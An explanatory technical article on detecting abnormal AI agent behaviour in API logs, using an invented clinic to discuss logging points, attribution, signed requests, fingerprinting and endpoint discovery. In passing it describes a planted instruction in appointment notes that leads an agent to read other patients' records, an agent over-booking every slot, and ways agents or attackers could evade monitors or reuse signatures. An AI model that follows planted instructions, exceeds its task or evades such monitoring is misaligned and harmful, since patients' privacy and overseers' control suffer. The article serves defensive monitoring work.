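# Finding, classifying and baselining API traffic to detect abnormal behaviour by AI agents

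## API calls, AI agents and the task of detection

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or an action from another. A travel site, for example, calls an airline's API to find the free seats on a flight. Each operation the API offers, such as listing seats or reserving one, is an endpoint. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Most business software takes instructions from other programs through an API, so an agent that books, pays for, looks up or deletes something usually does so by sending API calls, which whoever runs the software can log. The task of detection is to find the calls, or sequences of calls, in that log where an agent did something its owner would not have wanted.

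In an invented example, a clinic's patients book appointments through a chat window. An AI support agent reads their messages and uses three endpoints. GET /appointments lists free and taken slots, POST /appointments books a slot, and GET /patients/{id} returns one patient's record, where {id} is the patient's number. A fourth endpoint, GET /v1/export, dates from the first version of the service, when a reporting program used it to fetch every patient record in one file. The clinic dropped the program years ago and removed the endpoint from its documentation but never switched it off, so any caller with a working credential can still use it.

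### The parts of a call

When the agent looks up patient 4821, its software sends a few lines of text over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers also use, and gets a few lines back:

```
GET /patients/4821?fields=name,phone HTTP/1.1
Host: api.clinic.example
Authorization: Bearer 9f2c71d0

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

{"id": 4821, "name": "R. Amsel", "phone": "555 0142"}
```

GET is the method, or kind of operation. By convention, GET reads, POST creates, PUT and PATCH change, and DELETE removes, but a developer can still write a GET that deletes data. The path is /patients/4821. Its last part changes from patient to patient, so a monitor that counts such calls together replaces the number with a placeholder, producing a path template. The host, api.clinic.example, identifies the server. Parameters narrow the request. One is in the path (4821) and another follows the question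 mark (fields). A POST call usually carries more parameters in its body, such as the patient's number and the chosen slot. The string after "Bearer" is the credential. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, and the server looks it up to identify the caller and check what that caller may do.

The reply starts with a response code. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, 401 means the credential was missing or invalid, 403 means the server refuses the request, 404 means it found nothing at that path, and 429 means the caller has sent too many requests. The body follows, here a name and a phone number. A string of 403s suggests that the caller is requesting things it isn't allowed to access. Successful calls are harder to interpret, because a 200 looks the same whether or not the server should have allowed the request.

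A gateway often sits between the caller and the service. According to *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the gateway matches each request to an endpoint, applies that endpoint's policy (checking the credential, for example, or limiting the request rate) and passes the request to a running copy of the service. This makes the gateway a natural place to keep the log, although Chandramouli and Butcher point out that callers inside an organisation often reach its APIs without going through a gateway.

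Developers define well-formed calls in an OpenAPI specification, a file in a standard format that describes an HTTP API, which they write by hand or generate from their code. For each path and method, the file records each parameter's type and whether it is required, the shape of the request body, the possible response codes with the shape of each reply, and the kind of credential needed. The clinic's file would state that GET /patients/{id} takes a whole number and a bearer token and returns either a patient record or a 404. A program can check live calls against the file and catch a call to an unlisted path or a letter where a number belongs. The format has no standard way to specify which patients a given caller may look up, how many lookups an hour are reasonable, or what order the calls should come in, so these checks can miss much of the trouble an agent can cause.

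### From a goal to a call

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TRACEAEGIS*, a paper on detecting anomalies in agents' use of tools, write an agent's behaviour as a policy π that picks the next action:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t, G, \mathcal{T}), \qquad h_t = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

G is the goal, 𝒯 is the set of tools, and h is the history up to step t, which lists every action so far and its result. An action is either a tool call or a "finish" action that ends the run.

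Suppose patient 4821 asks the clinic's agent for a check-up next Tuesday morning. The model receives the message with a description of its tools and outputs a small structured object, typically in JSON (a plain-text data format), containing the name of a tool and its arguments (find slots, Tuesday). Ordinary software around the model reads the object, sends GET /appointments with the right date and adds the reply to the history. With the free slots now in its input, the model outputs a call for the patient's record, which the software fetches with GET /patients/4821, and then a call to make the booking, which the software sends as POST /appointments. Finally, the model writes a message to the patient. In this run, each of the three tool calls produced one API call. A developer could instead give the model a single "book a check-up" tool whose code sends all three requests, in which case one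 tool call would appear in the API's log as three events.

A developer can connect tools to an agent by writing custom code that binds each function to a particular API. Liu and colleagues explain that this gets unwieldy as models and tools multiply, and that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces the custom code with a common interface. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP as an open standard in November 2024. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The agent's software reads the list, sends its tool call to the server and gets back a structured result. If the tool calls a web service, the MCP server sends the HTTP request. The clinic's API receives much the same GET /patients/4821 request either way, but with MCP the request comes from the MCP server, which makes it harder to tell which agent was behind the call.

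### How many organisations run agents on their APIs

Postman, which sells software for building and testing APIs and so has an interest in the result, produced the largest recent count of organisations with agents calling their APIs in production. It surveyed 8,953 developers, architects and executives, and 25.1% of the organisations had such agents, according to ITmedia's Japanese report, *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か*. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026), published on the trade site Help Net Security in November 2026, reports that only 13.2% described their APIs as ready for agents. About 44% of respondents came from Europe, the Middle East and Africa and a quarter from North America. All of them work with APIs in some way, so the share with agents in production is probably lower among organisations at large.

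MCP has spread further, if trials are counted. In the same survey, 55.6% of organisations were trialling or running it. Postman's *2025 State of the API Report* (2025) had reported that 10% of developers used it regularly. The two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because Postman's counts developers who use MCP regularly, while the other includes organisations that are only trialling it.

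Monitoring of agents lags behind their use. According to ITmedia, only 21.8% of organisations monitor or audit what their agents do, and 30.1% let agents share the credentials of ordinary API clients, so an agent looks like any other script in the logs. Many organisations also do not publish a machine-readable specification for every API. Among those that design the API before the software around it ("API-first"), 42.5% do, compared with 18.0% of other organisations. When asked what worried them about agents on their APIs, 45.5% of respondents chose access beyond the agent's permissions, 35.8% chose destructive or irreversible operations, and 35.3% chose excessive calls and sudden costs.

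A second vendor survey, Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), also found growth. It covered 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain. The share of their organisations with more than 150 agents rose from 7% in the April 2026 release to 16% in November. Just over half reported a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past year. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, and both surveys depend on what respondents know and choose to report about their own employers.

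### How agent traffic differs from other traffic

Traffic from a phone app is fairly regular because its developers decided in advance which calls each screen sends, and a person has to read the screen before tapping again. Traffic from a fixed script is even more regular, with the same calls in the same order, often at the same minute every night. An agent's calls depend on the model's output at each step.

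The evidence is most direct for the order of calls. Liu and colleagues observed that an agent can complete the same task with its tools in different orders. Their example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. Given someone with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it may consult the orthopaedics tool and then the psychiatry tool, or the reverse, and both runs are normal. This observation establishes that order varies, but not how much it varies for other agents and tasks.

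The claim that agents send calls in bursts is plausible but mostly unsupported by data. The clinic's agent sits idle until a patient writes, then sends several calls within seconds, and it may repeat a failed call many times. Kaithapuram (2026), in *Your Agent Is an API Client. Defend It Like One*, asserts that agents can overwhelm APIs and duplicate requests. Help Net Security's *Postman Passport controls API access without exposing credentials* (2026), an article on a product launch, says agents call APIs at 1,000 times the human rate, but gives no data. According to Under30CEO's *API First Companies Lead the Race to Serve AI Agents*, Postman's own counts show that agent requests through its MCP server grew 3.3 times between May and October 2026, to more than 2 million a month. These monthly totals show growth, but not whether the calls came in bursts. Just over half of the tool calls created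 or changed something, which is relevant to the damage agents could do, and one might have expected them mainly to read.

The third claim, that an update to the model or its prompt changes the traffic, is a deduction from the formula above, where π stands for the model together with its instructions. Replacing either one can change which call follows the same history, even if the clinic has not changed its API. This very likely happens at least sometimes, but we cannot deduce from the formula how much a typical update shifts the mix or order of calls.

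An agent's normal behaviour is therefore more varied and less stable than a script's. If the clinic's detector flags every unfamiliar order of calls, it will flag harmless bookings all day, but loosening it until the complaints stop may also let a bad session through.

### What can go wrong, in the terms of the OWASP list

Liu and colleagues trace abnormal actions to two inputs. A user may ask for something outside the agent's purpose, as when a patient tells the clinic's agent to list everyone with a booking on Tuesday. A tool may also return something misleading, by accident or because an attacker planted it. For example, the notes on an appointment could contain a sentence telling the agent to drop its task and fetch other patients' records. A model can also make an error that neither input caused, such as writing 4812 instead of 4821. The log alone does not separate these cases, because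 GET /patients/4812 looks the same whether it came from a patient's improper request, a planted instruction or two swapped digits.

Security engineers already share a vocabulary for the weaknesses that such calls exploit. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) has published a top ten of web application risks since 2003, and it later added a list for APIs, the API Security Top 10. *OWASP API Security Top 10 project* dates the list's two editions to December 2019 and June 2023. Three of the 2023 entries fit the clinic closely.

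The first on the list, API1, is broken object level authorization, in which the server checks that a credential is genuine but not whether its holder may see the requested object. An attacker can take a call that is legitimate for their own record and substitute the ID of someone else's. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* gives the example of a shop owner who changes shop1 to shop2 in the path and receives another shop's financial information. KushoAI, a company that sells API testing, analysed 1.4 million test executions across 2,616 organisations. Express Computer's *One in three API failures is a security issue* reports that 91% of test suites verified that an API requires authentication, while 29% verified that it enforces access correctly across users. The problem is harder for the clinic because its support agent serves every patient. The agent's credential has to open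 every record, so a rule that ties one credential to one patient would break the service.

API9, improper inventory management, covers endpoints that the owner has lost track of. According to *API9:2023 不適切なインベントリ管理 (Improper Inventory Management)*, a Japanese translation of the entry, old versions tend to run unpatched and with weaker security requirements, and may be connected to the same database of real data as the current version. GET /v1/export is one such endpoint, so the clinic could secure GET /patients/{id} perfectly and still expose every record through the old path.

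API6, unrestricted access to sensitive business flows, covers cases where each call is legitimate and the harm comes from automation. A patient who books one slot through POST /appointments is using the service as intended. An agent told to "make sure I get one" might book every free slot for the next month, leaving none for the clinic's other patients, without breaking any rule about who may make which calls.

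One attack can also combine several entries. SecurityWeek described a typical chain in which a breach begins at a forgotten API (API9), the API exposes sensitive user data (API1), and the attacker builds a bot to exploit the flaw as far and as fast as possible (API6). An agent is already automated, so the last step needs no separate bot. In the API6 case, as in many API1 cases, the calls are valid in form, with a genuine credential, an endpoint the clinic permits, and well-formed parameters.

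### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector sorts traffic into flagged and not flagged, usually by the session, a series of calls attributed to one caller and analysed together. Say the clinic's agent has 10,000 sessions in a month, of which 20 are harmful, and a detector produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
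| Total | 116 | 9,884 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 100 of 9,980, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, here 16 of 116, or about 14%. About six in seven of the alerts the clinic reviews will be false alarms, despite the low false positive rate, because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 500 to 1.

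This affects how to read published results, because researchers usually test on data with a far higher share of attacks than a live service would have. Liu and colleagues' test set has 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal behaviours for each of its two scenarios. In either scenario, the clinic's detector would flag 240 abnormal runs and 13 benign ones at the same recall and false positive rate, giving a precision of 95%. Recall and the false positive rate can carry over from a test set to a live service if the traffic is similar enough, but precision carries over only if harmful sessions are also equally common in both.

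## Recording calls and tying them to an agent

Those counts depend on every call being in the log and every session belonging to a known caller, but often neither is true. A monitor can copy calls at several points between the agent and the API, but no point captures everything. A logged call may also carry a credential that several programs share, so nobody can tell which program made it.

### Points where a monitor can record calls

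API calls normally travel inside TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, so a monitor in the middle of the connection collects unreadable bytes. The plain text is available only at the two ends. This explains many of the differences in the table.

| Recording point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway or reverse proxy | Method, path, headers, credential, response code, and bodies if the owner keeps them | Calls that go around it, including many internal ones; the prompt |
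| Service-mesh sidecar | Much the same for calls between internal services, plus the calling service's identity | Services without a sidecar; content that the calling program encrypted itself; the prompt |
| Mirrored network packets | Addresses, timing and sizes for all traffic on the link | The content of encrypted traffic; packets lost under heavy load |
| Kernel-level tracing (eBPF) | Plain text and the process that sent it; prompts too, on the agent's machine | Machines without the tracer; TLS libraries it has no hook for |
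| MCP gateway | Tool names, arguments, results and the connected client | The HTTP requests behind a tool; calls outside MCP; usually the prompt |
| Agent operator's logs | Prompt, history, tool calls, model version | Other users of the same credential; requests sent by code the agent wrote |

A gateway is a kind of reverse proxy, a server that accepts requests on behalf of the services behind it. The caller's TLS connection ends at the gateway, so the gateway has the full request and reply in plain text and can match the credential to an account. Owners often store much less, because request and reply bodies take up space and, at a clinic, contain medical data. A log may keep only the time, account, method, path and response code.

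Some owners also keep only a random sample of requests, which is fine for charting server load but bad for detecting misbehaviour. If the clinic's gateway kept one request in a hundred, an agent could read 50 records it had no reason to read, with about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of those requests would be kept. All three calls of a booking would be kept only about once in a million bookings, so a detector could hardly learn their usual order. Sampling whole sessions at the same rate preserves the order but still loses about 99 of every 100 incidents.

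Chandramouli and Butcher pointed out that internal callers often skip the gateway. A service mesh can record some of the calls the gateway misses. It puts a small proxy, called a sidecar, beside each copy of a service and routes that copy's incoming and outgoing traffic through it. Sidecars commonly authenticate each other with certificates, so the log can include the calling service's name as well as its network address. If a program encrypts a call to an outside API before it reaches the sidecar, the sidecar can usually record only the host name and the number of bytes.

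Mirroring, in which a network switch or cloud network copies each packet to a monitor, needs no change to any program. It includes packets from callers nobody knew about, so it also helps with endpoint discovery. The content stays encrypted, and the server's private key alone can no longer decrypt it, because current versions of TLS use temporary keys for each connection. Packet sizes and timing remain visible, and can reveal which agent is in use and what kind of task it is doing. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, cut the encrypted traffic between users and agents into short time slices, counted packets and bytes in each slice, and trained a neural network on the counts. It identified which of 50 agents was in use with a macro F1 of 0.866 (F1 combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1, and macro F1 averages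 it over all agents). It also sorted the traffic into five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy.

These results come from the link between user and agent, where a generated image or a slow search produces a distinctive burst. Calls from an agent to an API may be less distinctive, so the scores don't apply to them. The study still gives a reason to guard mirrored packets, even when nobody can read them. From the agents that 49 volunteers used, Zhang and colleagues identified the right occupational group, out of twelve, within three guesses for 69.1% of the volunteers. Three random guesses would succeed 25% of the time.

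eBPF is a way to load small, automatically checked programs into an operating system's kernel, where they can observe other programs without changing them. *AgentSight* (2025) uses it to join the content of an agent's TLS traffic with the system actions that follow. *AgentLoupe* (2026), a later tracer, attaches hooks to the two functions in the OpenSSL and BoringSSL libraries that send and receive encrypted data. The hooks copy each request just before encryption and each reply just after decryption. Further hooks record when a process starts another program, writes a file or opens a connection. The kernel gives each new, independent prompt a number and labels the activity with it, so an investigator can trace a file write or a network call back to the prompt that led to it.

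The design needs no proxy and no change to the agent's code, but the hook has to fit the TLS library in use, so the tracer misses an agent that uses an unusual library until someone adds a hook for it. *AgentLoupe* also caps each captured record at roughly 128 KiB and identifies prompts by keyword, which could fail on a new message format. Where the tracer runs matters more than either limit. A tracer on the API's server collects roughly what a gateway would, while one on the agent's machine can also collect the prompts and the requests from any script the agent wrote and ran.

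An MCP gateway sits between the agent's software and the MCP servers that offer it tools. At the clinic, the gateway would log a call to the "book a check-up" tool with its arguments, but not the three HTTP requests that the tool then sends. If the agent can run shell commands, it can also call the API directly, and the gateway won't log those calls.

### What the owner and the operator each know

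The API's owner can have a complete record of what happened to its data but very little evidence of why. The agent's operator has the prompts and the model's outputs, but only for its own agent. If an agent calls GET /patients/4812, for example, the operator can look up the conversation and find that the patient gave the number 4821 and the model wrote 4812. The owner sees a successful lookup and can't tell from it that the agent requested the wrong record.

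The owner's one advantage is that its log covers every caller. If a second program starts using the agent's credential, the gateway's log will record calls that the agent never made, while the operator's logs will still look normal.

The clinic owns the API and operates the agent, so it can join the gateway's log to the agent's log, using a random identifier that the agent's software adds to each request and the gateway stores. Calls that carry the agent's credential but match no tool call in the agent's log are worth investigating, because either another program has the credential or the agent is sending requests outside its tools. When a patient uses another company's assistant, the clinic has only the gateway's log unless that company agrees to share its own.

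### Shared keys and service accounts

An API key is a fixed string that an owner issues to a developer, whose programs send it with every request. The key identifies an account, and any program that has the key can use that account. A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person. An owner can create one for each program, with its own permissions, but this is optional. Many organisations in Postman's survey let agents share credentials with other programs.

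Suppose the clinic runs its support agent and a nightly script under one service account. The agent looks up 30 patients an hour during a ten-hour day. At 2 a.m. the script reads all 5,000 patient records within an hour to prepare reminders. As a simple baseline, the clinic counts the GET /patients/{id} calls in each hour, takes the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) over the 24 hours, and raises an alert when an hour's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean.

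| Traffic in the baseline | Mean per hour | Standard deviation | Alert above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 12.5 | 14.8 | 57 |
| Agent and script together | 221 | 997 | 3,211 |

One afternoon, a planted instruction leads the agent to read 2,000 records in an hour. That is 35 times the alert level for the agent alone, but it triggers no alert because the shared baseline puts the level at 3,211. The script's harmless 5,000 calls trigger an alert every night, until someone tires of the false alarms and raises the level further.

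Comparing each hour only with the same hour on earlier days would catch the afternoon incident, but at 2 a.m. a few hundred extra reads by the agent could still pass for ordinary variation in the script's workload. The script also reads patient records in numerical order, much as an attacker would when changing the patient number to access other people's records. A detector that learns from the shared account will treat that pattern as normal for the agent.

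Separate service accounts solve the problem with little effort. A new account has no history, but peer groups of similar callers can partly make up for that. The same mixing occurs when one MCP server uses a single credential to call the API for several agents. In that case, the server has to pass on which agent made each tool call.

### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Even with its own account, the clinic's agent works for every patient, and the log doesn't show which patient it was serving. Delegated tokens can add that information. OAuth is a standard framework through which a user lets a program act for them at another service without giving it a password. An authorisation server checks the user's consent and issues a token, often as a signed piece of JSON. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, defines an "act" field for the party that acts on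 the user's behalf. For the clinic, the contents might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.clinic.example",
  "aud": "https://api.clinic.example",
  "sub": "patient-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "scope": "records:read appointments:write",
  "exp": 1794400900
}
```

Here "sub" identifies the patient, "act" identifies the agent, "scope" lists what the token permits and "exp" gives its expiry time. To get such a token, the agent's software sends the patient's token and proof of its own identity to the authorisation server, which returns a new token that identifies both. A monitor can then build one baseline for the agent across all patients and still check each call against the patient concerned. The API can also refuse a request for patient 4822's record if the token is for patient 4821, which it could not do when the agent's credential had to open every record.

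This works only if the authorisation server issues such tokens and the gateway logs both names. If the agent's software forwards the patient's own token, the log shows only the patient's name, so the agent's calls look like the patient's. The token also doesn't record what the patient asked for, and if it is an ordinary bearer token, anyone who steals a copy can use it.

### The User-Agent header and signed requests

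Delegated tokens need an authorisation server that the API trusts, so they don't help with an outside agent that arrives without prior arrangement. Such a program traditionally identifies itself in the User-Agent header, a line of text in each request that names the software, but anyone can copy that text. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, add that an agent driving a Chromium browser may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages render properly, which prevents it from giving its own name. Lists of network addresses are also weak evidence, because an agent may rent its addresses from a cloud company that rents to many others. A separate secret for every website would be stronger, but an agent that visits the whole web can't arrange that many.

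Their document is a draft from the Web Bot Auth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites, and Major works at Google. The draft applies an existing standard, HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), to automated traffic. A signed request to the clinic from an outside assistant could look like this, with the long values shortened:

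```
GET /appointments?date=2026-11-17 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.clinic.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1794400000;expires=1794400300;
    keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:kT0x...:
```

The process has five steps:

1. The assistant's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
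2. For each request, the assistant's software chooses which parts to sign. The draft requires the host ("@authority") or the full address, plus the Signature-Agent entry. The signature also carries its creation and expiry times and the key's identifier.
3. The software signs those parts with the private key and adds the three headers that begin with "Signature".
4. The clinic's server reads the address in Signature-Agent and fetches the public keys from it, unless it already has a recent copy.
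5. The server rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the key that "keyid" identifies. If the check succeeds, it attributes the request to the address that supplied the key.

The server must look up each key by "keyid" and address together. If it searched by "keyid" alone, an attacker whose public key it had already stored from another site could sign a request with the matching private key while naming assistant.example in the header. The signature would verify, and the server would attribute the request to assistant.example. The assistant's operator couldn't detect or stop this, because the server would never fetch the operator's key file.

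A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message, but not that the request is fresh. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Until it expires, a signature that covers only the host and the Signature-Agent entry is valid for any method, path or body sent to that host. Someone who copied the request above could attach its signature to POST /appointments, although they would still need a credential that the clinic accepts. A signer can limit this reuse by also covering the method and path. Covering the body, which contains a booking's patient number and slot, requires an additional header with a digest of the body, which the draft leaves optional.

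The signature also does not show who runs the agent, whether its intentions are good or whether it may do what it asks. Meunier and Major exclude authorisation and delegation from the protocol, and they warn that a key tied to one person could be used to track that person. An assistant company might therefore sign for all of its customers under one address, and the clinic's baseline for that address would mix requests made for thousands of people, though the draft advises operators to use separate keys and directories for agents they want to tell apart. Pauly (2026) opened a call for the IETF's HTTP working group to adopt a related proposal, a new header for distributing signing keys. One of its four schemes supports delegation through signed JSON tokens.

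The protocol's main benefit for building a baseline is that an operator can replace its keys while keeping the same address, so the caller's history stays continuous. The draft has no way to revoke a key, however. If one is stolen, the operator can only remove it from the published file, and servers keep accepting it until their stored copies expire. An operator can also abandon a bad reputation by moving to a new address. Most requests carry no signature, and a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person, a script or an agent.

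### Identifying agents that do not declare themselves

When an agent gives no name or signature, a monitor can try to recognise it from how it connects and behaves. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran six agents that control web browsers through the same seven pages, 30 times each. Thirty people visited the same pages, and three conventional crawlers each explored the site 30 times. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the visitor. For the first three kinds of signal below, the classifier had ten possible answers, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The fourth leaves out the crawlers, which do not run JavaScript, the code that web pages run in a browser.

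| Signals | Accuracy | Available if the client runs no JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | Yes |
| TLS and HTTP/2 settings | 76.7% | Yes |
| HTTP headers | 82.0% | Yes |
| Mouse, keyboard and page events | 100% | No |

The last column matters most here. An agent that calls an API through an ordinary HTTP library never loads a page, so there are no mouse or keyboard events to collect. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a paper on verifying agents, similarly lists one kind of observable signal for plain API clients and three for agents that control a browser. It also points out that scripts can use MCP and agent frameworks to pass as agents.

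The TLS signal comes from the ordered list of encryption methods that a client offers at the start of a connection, which varies between software. But one of the most distinctive differences among the six agents probably came from the processors of the machines they ran on. Headers were enough to identify Browser Use, an open-source framework, because 89% of its requests had combinations of headers that no real browser sends. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were almost identical at this level, and the classifier failed to identify Google's from either TLS or headers (an F1 of 0).

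Timing works much worse on short sessions. Over a whole visit it gave the 85.7% in the table, but over the first 30 requests its macro F1 was around 0.3. A booking at the clinic takes just three calls, so timing would probably work poorly there.

The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. With zero errors in 30 human sessions, the usual 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is still almost 10%. The participants all used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that laptop's TLS settings and headers instead of human visitors. Kang and colleagues did not test the classifier on later versions of the agents, and they expect its accuracy to decline as agents change.

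A larger experiment also found that behaviour in the page separates agents from people. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) collected 1,000 sessions from each of seven browsing agents and 546 from 56 students, who booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. They trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. Browser attributes, such as fonts and screen size, gave an F1 of only 0.82 because agents on the same machine often shared them. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement alone gave 0.9994, and combining them with the browser attributes gave 1. The test set had only about 109 human sessions, so the result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 2.7%.

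Some of these habits depend on the instructions. Claude's browser agent normally filled in text fields without pressing any keys, but when the prompt asked for keystrokes, it typed them less than a millisecond apart. A better-disguised agent could presumably add human-like delays. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested increasingly strong disguises, up to replaying recordings of real people's cursor movements, and still detected every agent session. It attributes this to traces the automation tool leaves in how it triggers events on the page, whatever path the cursor follows. All 1,025 agent sessions came from Claude driving Chrome through a single tool, Playwright, and the human sessions came from a separate dataset, so the test may partly have measured differences between the two datasets.

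*Known By Their Actions* (2026) used a browser agent's actions on the page to identify which of 14 models was controlling it, with a macro F1 of up to 0.96. This supports the earlier deduction that replacing the model changes the traffic, at least in a browser. The same experiment on API calls would be useful.

Cloudflare sells a form of this detection in a product called Precursor. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) announced on 13 July that the product was rolling out to all customers. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions* (2026) described this as general availability, but Cloudflare's own post, *Introducing Precursor* by Elmore and Wolters, put general availability later in the year.

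Cloudflare's Precursor inserts a script into a site's pages as they pass through Cloudflare's network. The script records pointer movement, typing rhythm (but not which keys are pressed), focus changes and page visibility, and sends the data back at intervals. Cloudflare's servers cross-check the signals, for example by confirming that keystrokes occur only while a text field is active. They also combine the signals over the session, so a bot can't clear its record by reloading the page. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the results don't affect visitors in "Monitor" mode but can change their bot score and lead to a challenge in "Armed" mode.

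Elmore and Wolters give no false positive rate or recall. The nearest independent evidence predates Precursor's launch. In May, Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare's existing detection caught one of their seven agents. No one has yet tested whether Precursor would catch the other six.

Precursor can help with API calls that come from a web page. In sample code from Cloudflare's documentation, the page's script sends its cookies with each API request, which lets Cloudflare connect the call to the session. The clinic could use this to judge whether a person or a program was typing into its chat window. But the agent's own calls come from the clinic's software, which never runs the inserted script.

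All of these methods also face the problem that agents are rare in ordinary traffic. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) left a test site open to unsolicited visitors for four months and found no clear match with any of the agents it had studied. Most visits came from scrapers, search and AI crawlers, and security scanners. On a site like that, even an excellent classifier could produce mainly false alarms.

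Fingerprints are more promising for telling apart callers that the owner already knows. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, each conventional crawler kept the same one or two TLS fingerprints through all 30 of its sessions. If the clinic couldn't split its service account straight away, it could log the TLS fingerprint of each call and use it to tell the nightly script from the agent. This would fail if both programs used the same HTTP library, or if they reached the gateway through a shared proxy that opened the connections for them.

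## Finding undocumented and forgotten endpoints

The clinic can't judge a call to an endpoint it doesn't know it has, even when it knows which agent made the call. A shadow API is an endpoint that is in use but missing from the owner's inventory. A forgotten API, which vendors often call a zombie API, is an old or retired endpoint that still answers requests. GET /v1/export has been a forgotten API since the clinic dropped its reporting program, and it also becomes a shadow API once somebody starts calling it.

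Most owners start with recorded traffic, because they already have it. Passive discovery turns a traffic log into a list of undocumented endpoints in five steps: separate API calls from other web traffic, reduce their paths to templates, drop junk requests, infer which parameters each endpoint takes, and remove the endpoints already in the inventory.

### From log lines to a list of endpoints

Suppose the clinic's website and API share a gateway, which recorded these six requests. The response code, content type and reply size in bytes follow each path.

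```
1  GET /patients/4821?fields=name,phone  200  application/json         53
2  GET /patients/4377?fields=name        200  application/json         32
3  GET /appointments?date=2026-11-17     200  application/json      2,140
4  GET /v1/export                        200  application/json  2,104,388
5  GET /assets/logo.png                  200  image/png             8,312
6  GET /wp-login.php                     404  text/html               162
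```

Line 5 is a request for a web page's logo. Line 6 came from a scanner that tries the login page of WordPress, a popular program for running websites, on every server it finds. The clinic doesn't use WordPress.

A rule that looks for "api" in the path would miss all of the clinic's API calls. File extensions help identify the logo, but many paths have none. Cloudflare's *Automatically discovering API endpoints and generating schemas using machine learning* (2023) gives the example of two paths with /users/ followed by the same long identifier, one of which ends in .jpg. The .jpg path is probably a picture, but the other could be an API call or a web page.

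Cloudflare's first discovery system relied on each customer to name the header or cookie that identified a session, then used it to pick out API traffic. It therefore missed login endpoints and any API open to callers without a session. In 2023 Cloudflare used this labelled traffic to train a classifier with CatBoost, a library that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its engineers cleaned the labels by hand and added examples of other web traffic. The classifier uses features such as the content type and file extension to estimate how likely a request is to belong to an API. Since the labels came from traffic with sessions, the classifier had to generalise to the endpoints that the first system had missed.

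That was the 2023 design. According to Cloudflare's current documentation, *Discovery*, the product identifies API traffic from several signals, including machine learning and, if the customer sets them up, session identifiers. The documentation doesn't name the machine learning model.

The next step is to recognise that lines 1 and 2 are the same operation. One method comes from tools that group similar lines in program logs, such as the open-source Drain3. In simplified form, the software drops everything after the question mark, splits the method and path into parts, and compares requests that have the same number of parts:

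$$s(a,b) = \frac{\text{number of positions with the same text}}{\text{number of positions}}$$

If s reaches a chosen threshold, the software merges the two requests and puts a placeholder wherever they differ. Lines 1 and 2 become (GET, patients, 4821) and (GET, patients, 4377), which match in two positions out of three, so s = 0.67. Line 4 becomes (GET, v1, export), which matches them only in GET, so s = 0.33. Line 3 has only two parts and stays separate. The threshold determines what happens to the other three:

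| Threshold | Endpoints from lines 1, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | GET /{var1}/{var2} |
| 0.5 | GET /patients/{var1} and GET /v1/export |
| 0.7 | GET /patients/4821, GET /patients/4377 and GET /v1/export |

At 0.3, the export shares a template with thousands of harmless lookups. At 0.7, one endpoint is split into 5,000, one for each of the clinic's patients. Most would have too few calls for a baseline, and each new patient would look like a new undocumented endpoint.

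The middle threshold works only because the export happens to have a different first part. If the developers had called it /patients/export, it would match line 1 in two positions out of three, as another patient's record does, and no threshold could separate them. The software can fix this by replacing every number with the same marker before comparing paths. Lines 1 and 2 then match completely, while /patients/export still scores 0.67 against them, so a threshold of 0.7 keeps it separate. This is harder when an API identifies its records by names or its own codes, as Cloudflare also reports. Reply size is a useful second check, since a template whose replies range from 32 bytes to 2 megabytes probably covers more than one operation.

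Line 6 is junk, and the simplest way to remove it is to count only successful requests. Traceable's *Discovery*, the documentation for a competing product, describes a filter that skips traffic it identifies as malicious or junk and records an endpoint only after a response code in the 200s or 300s. Cloudflare counts only codes in the 200s and requires at least 500 requests within ten days.

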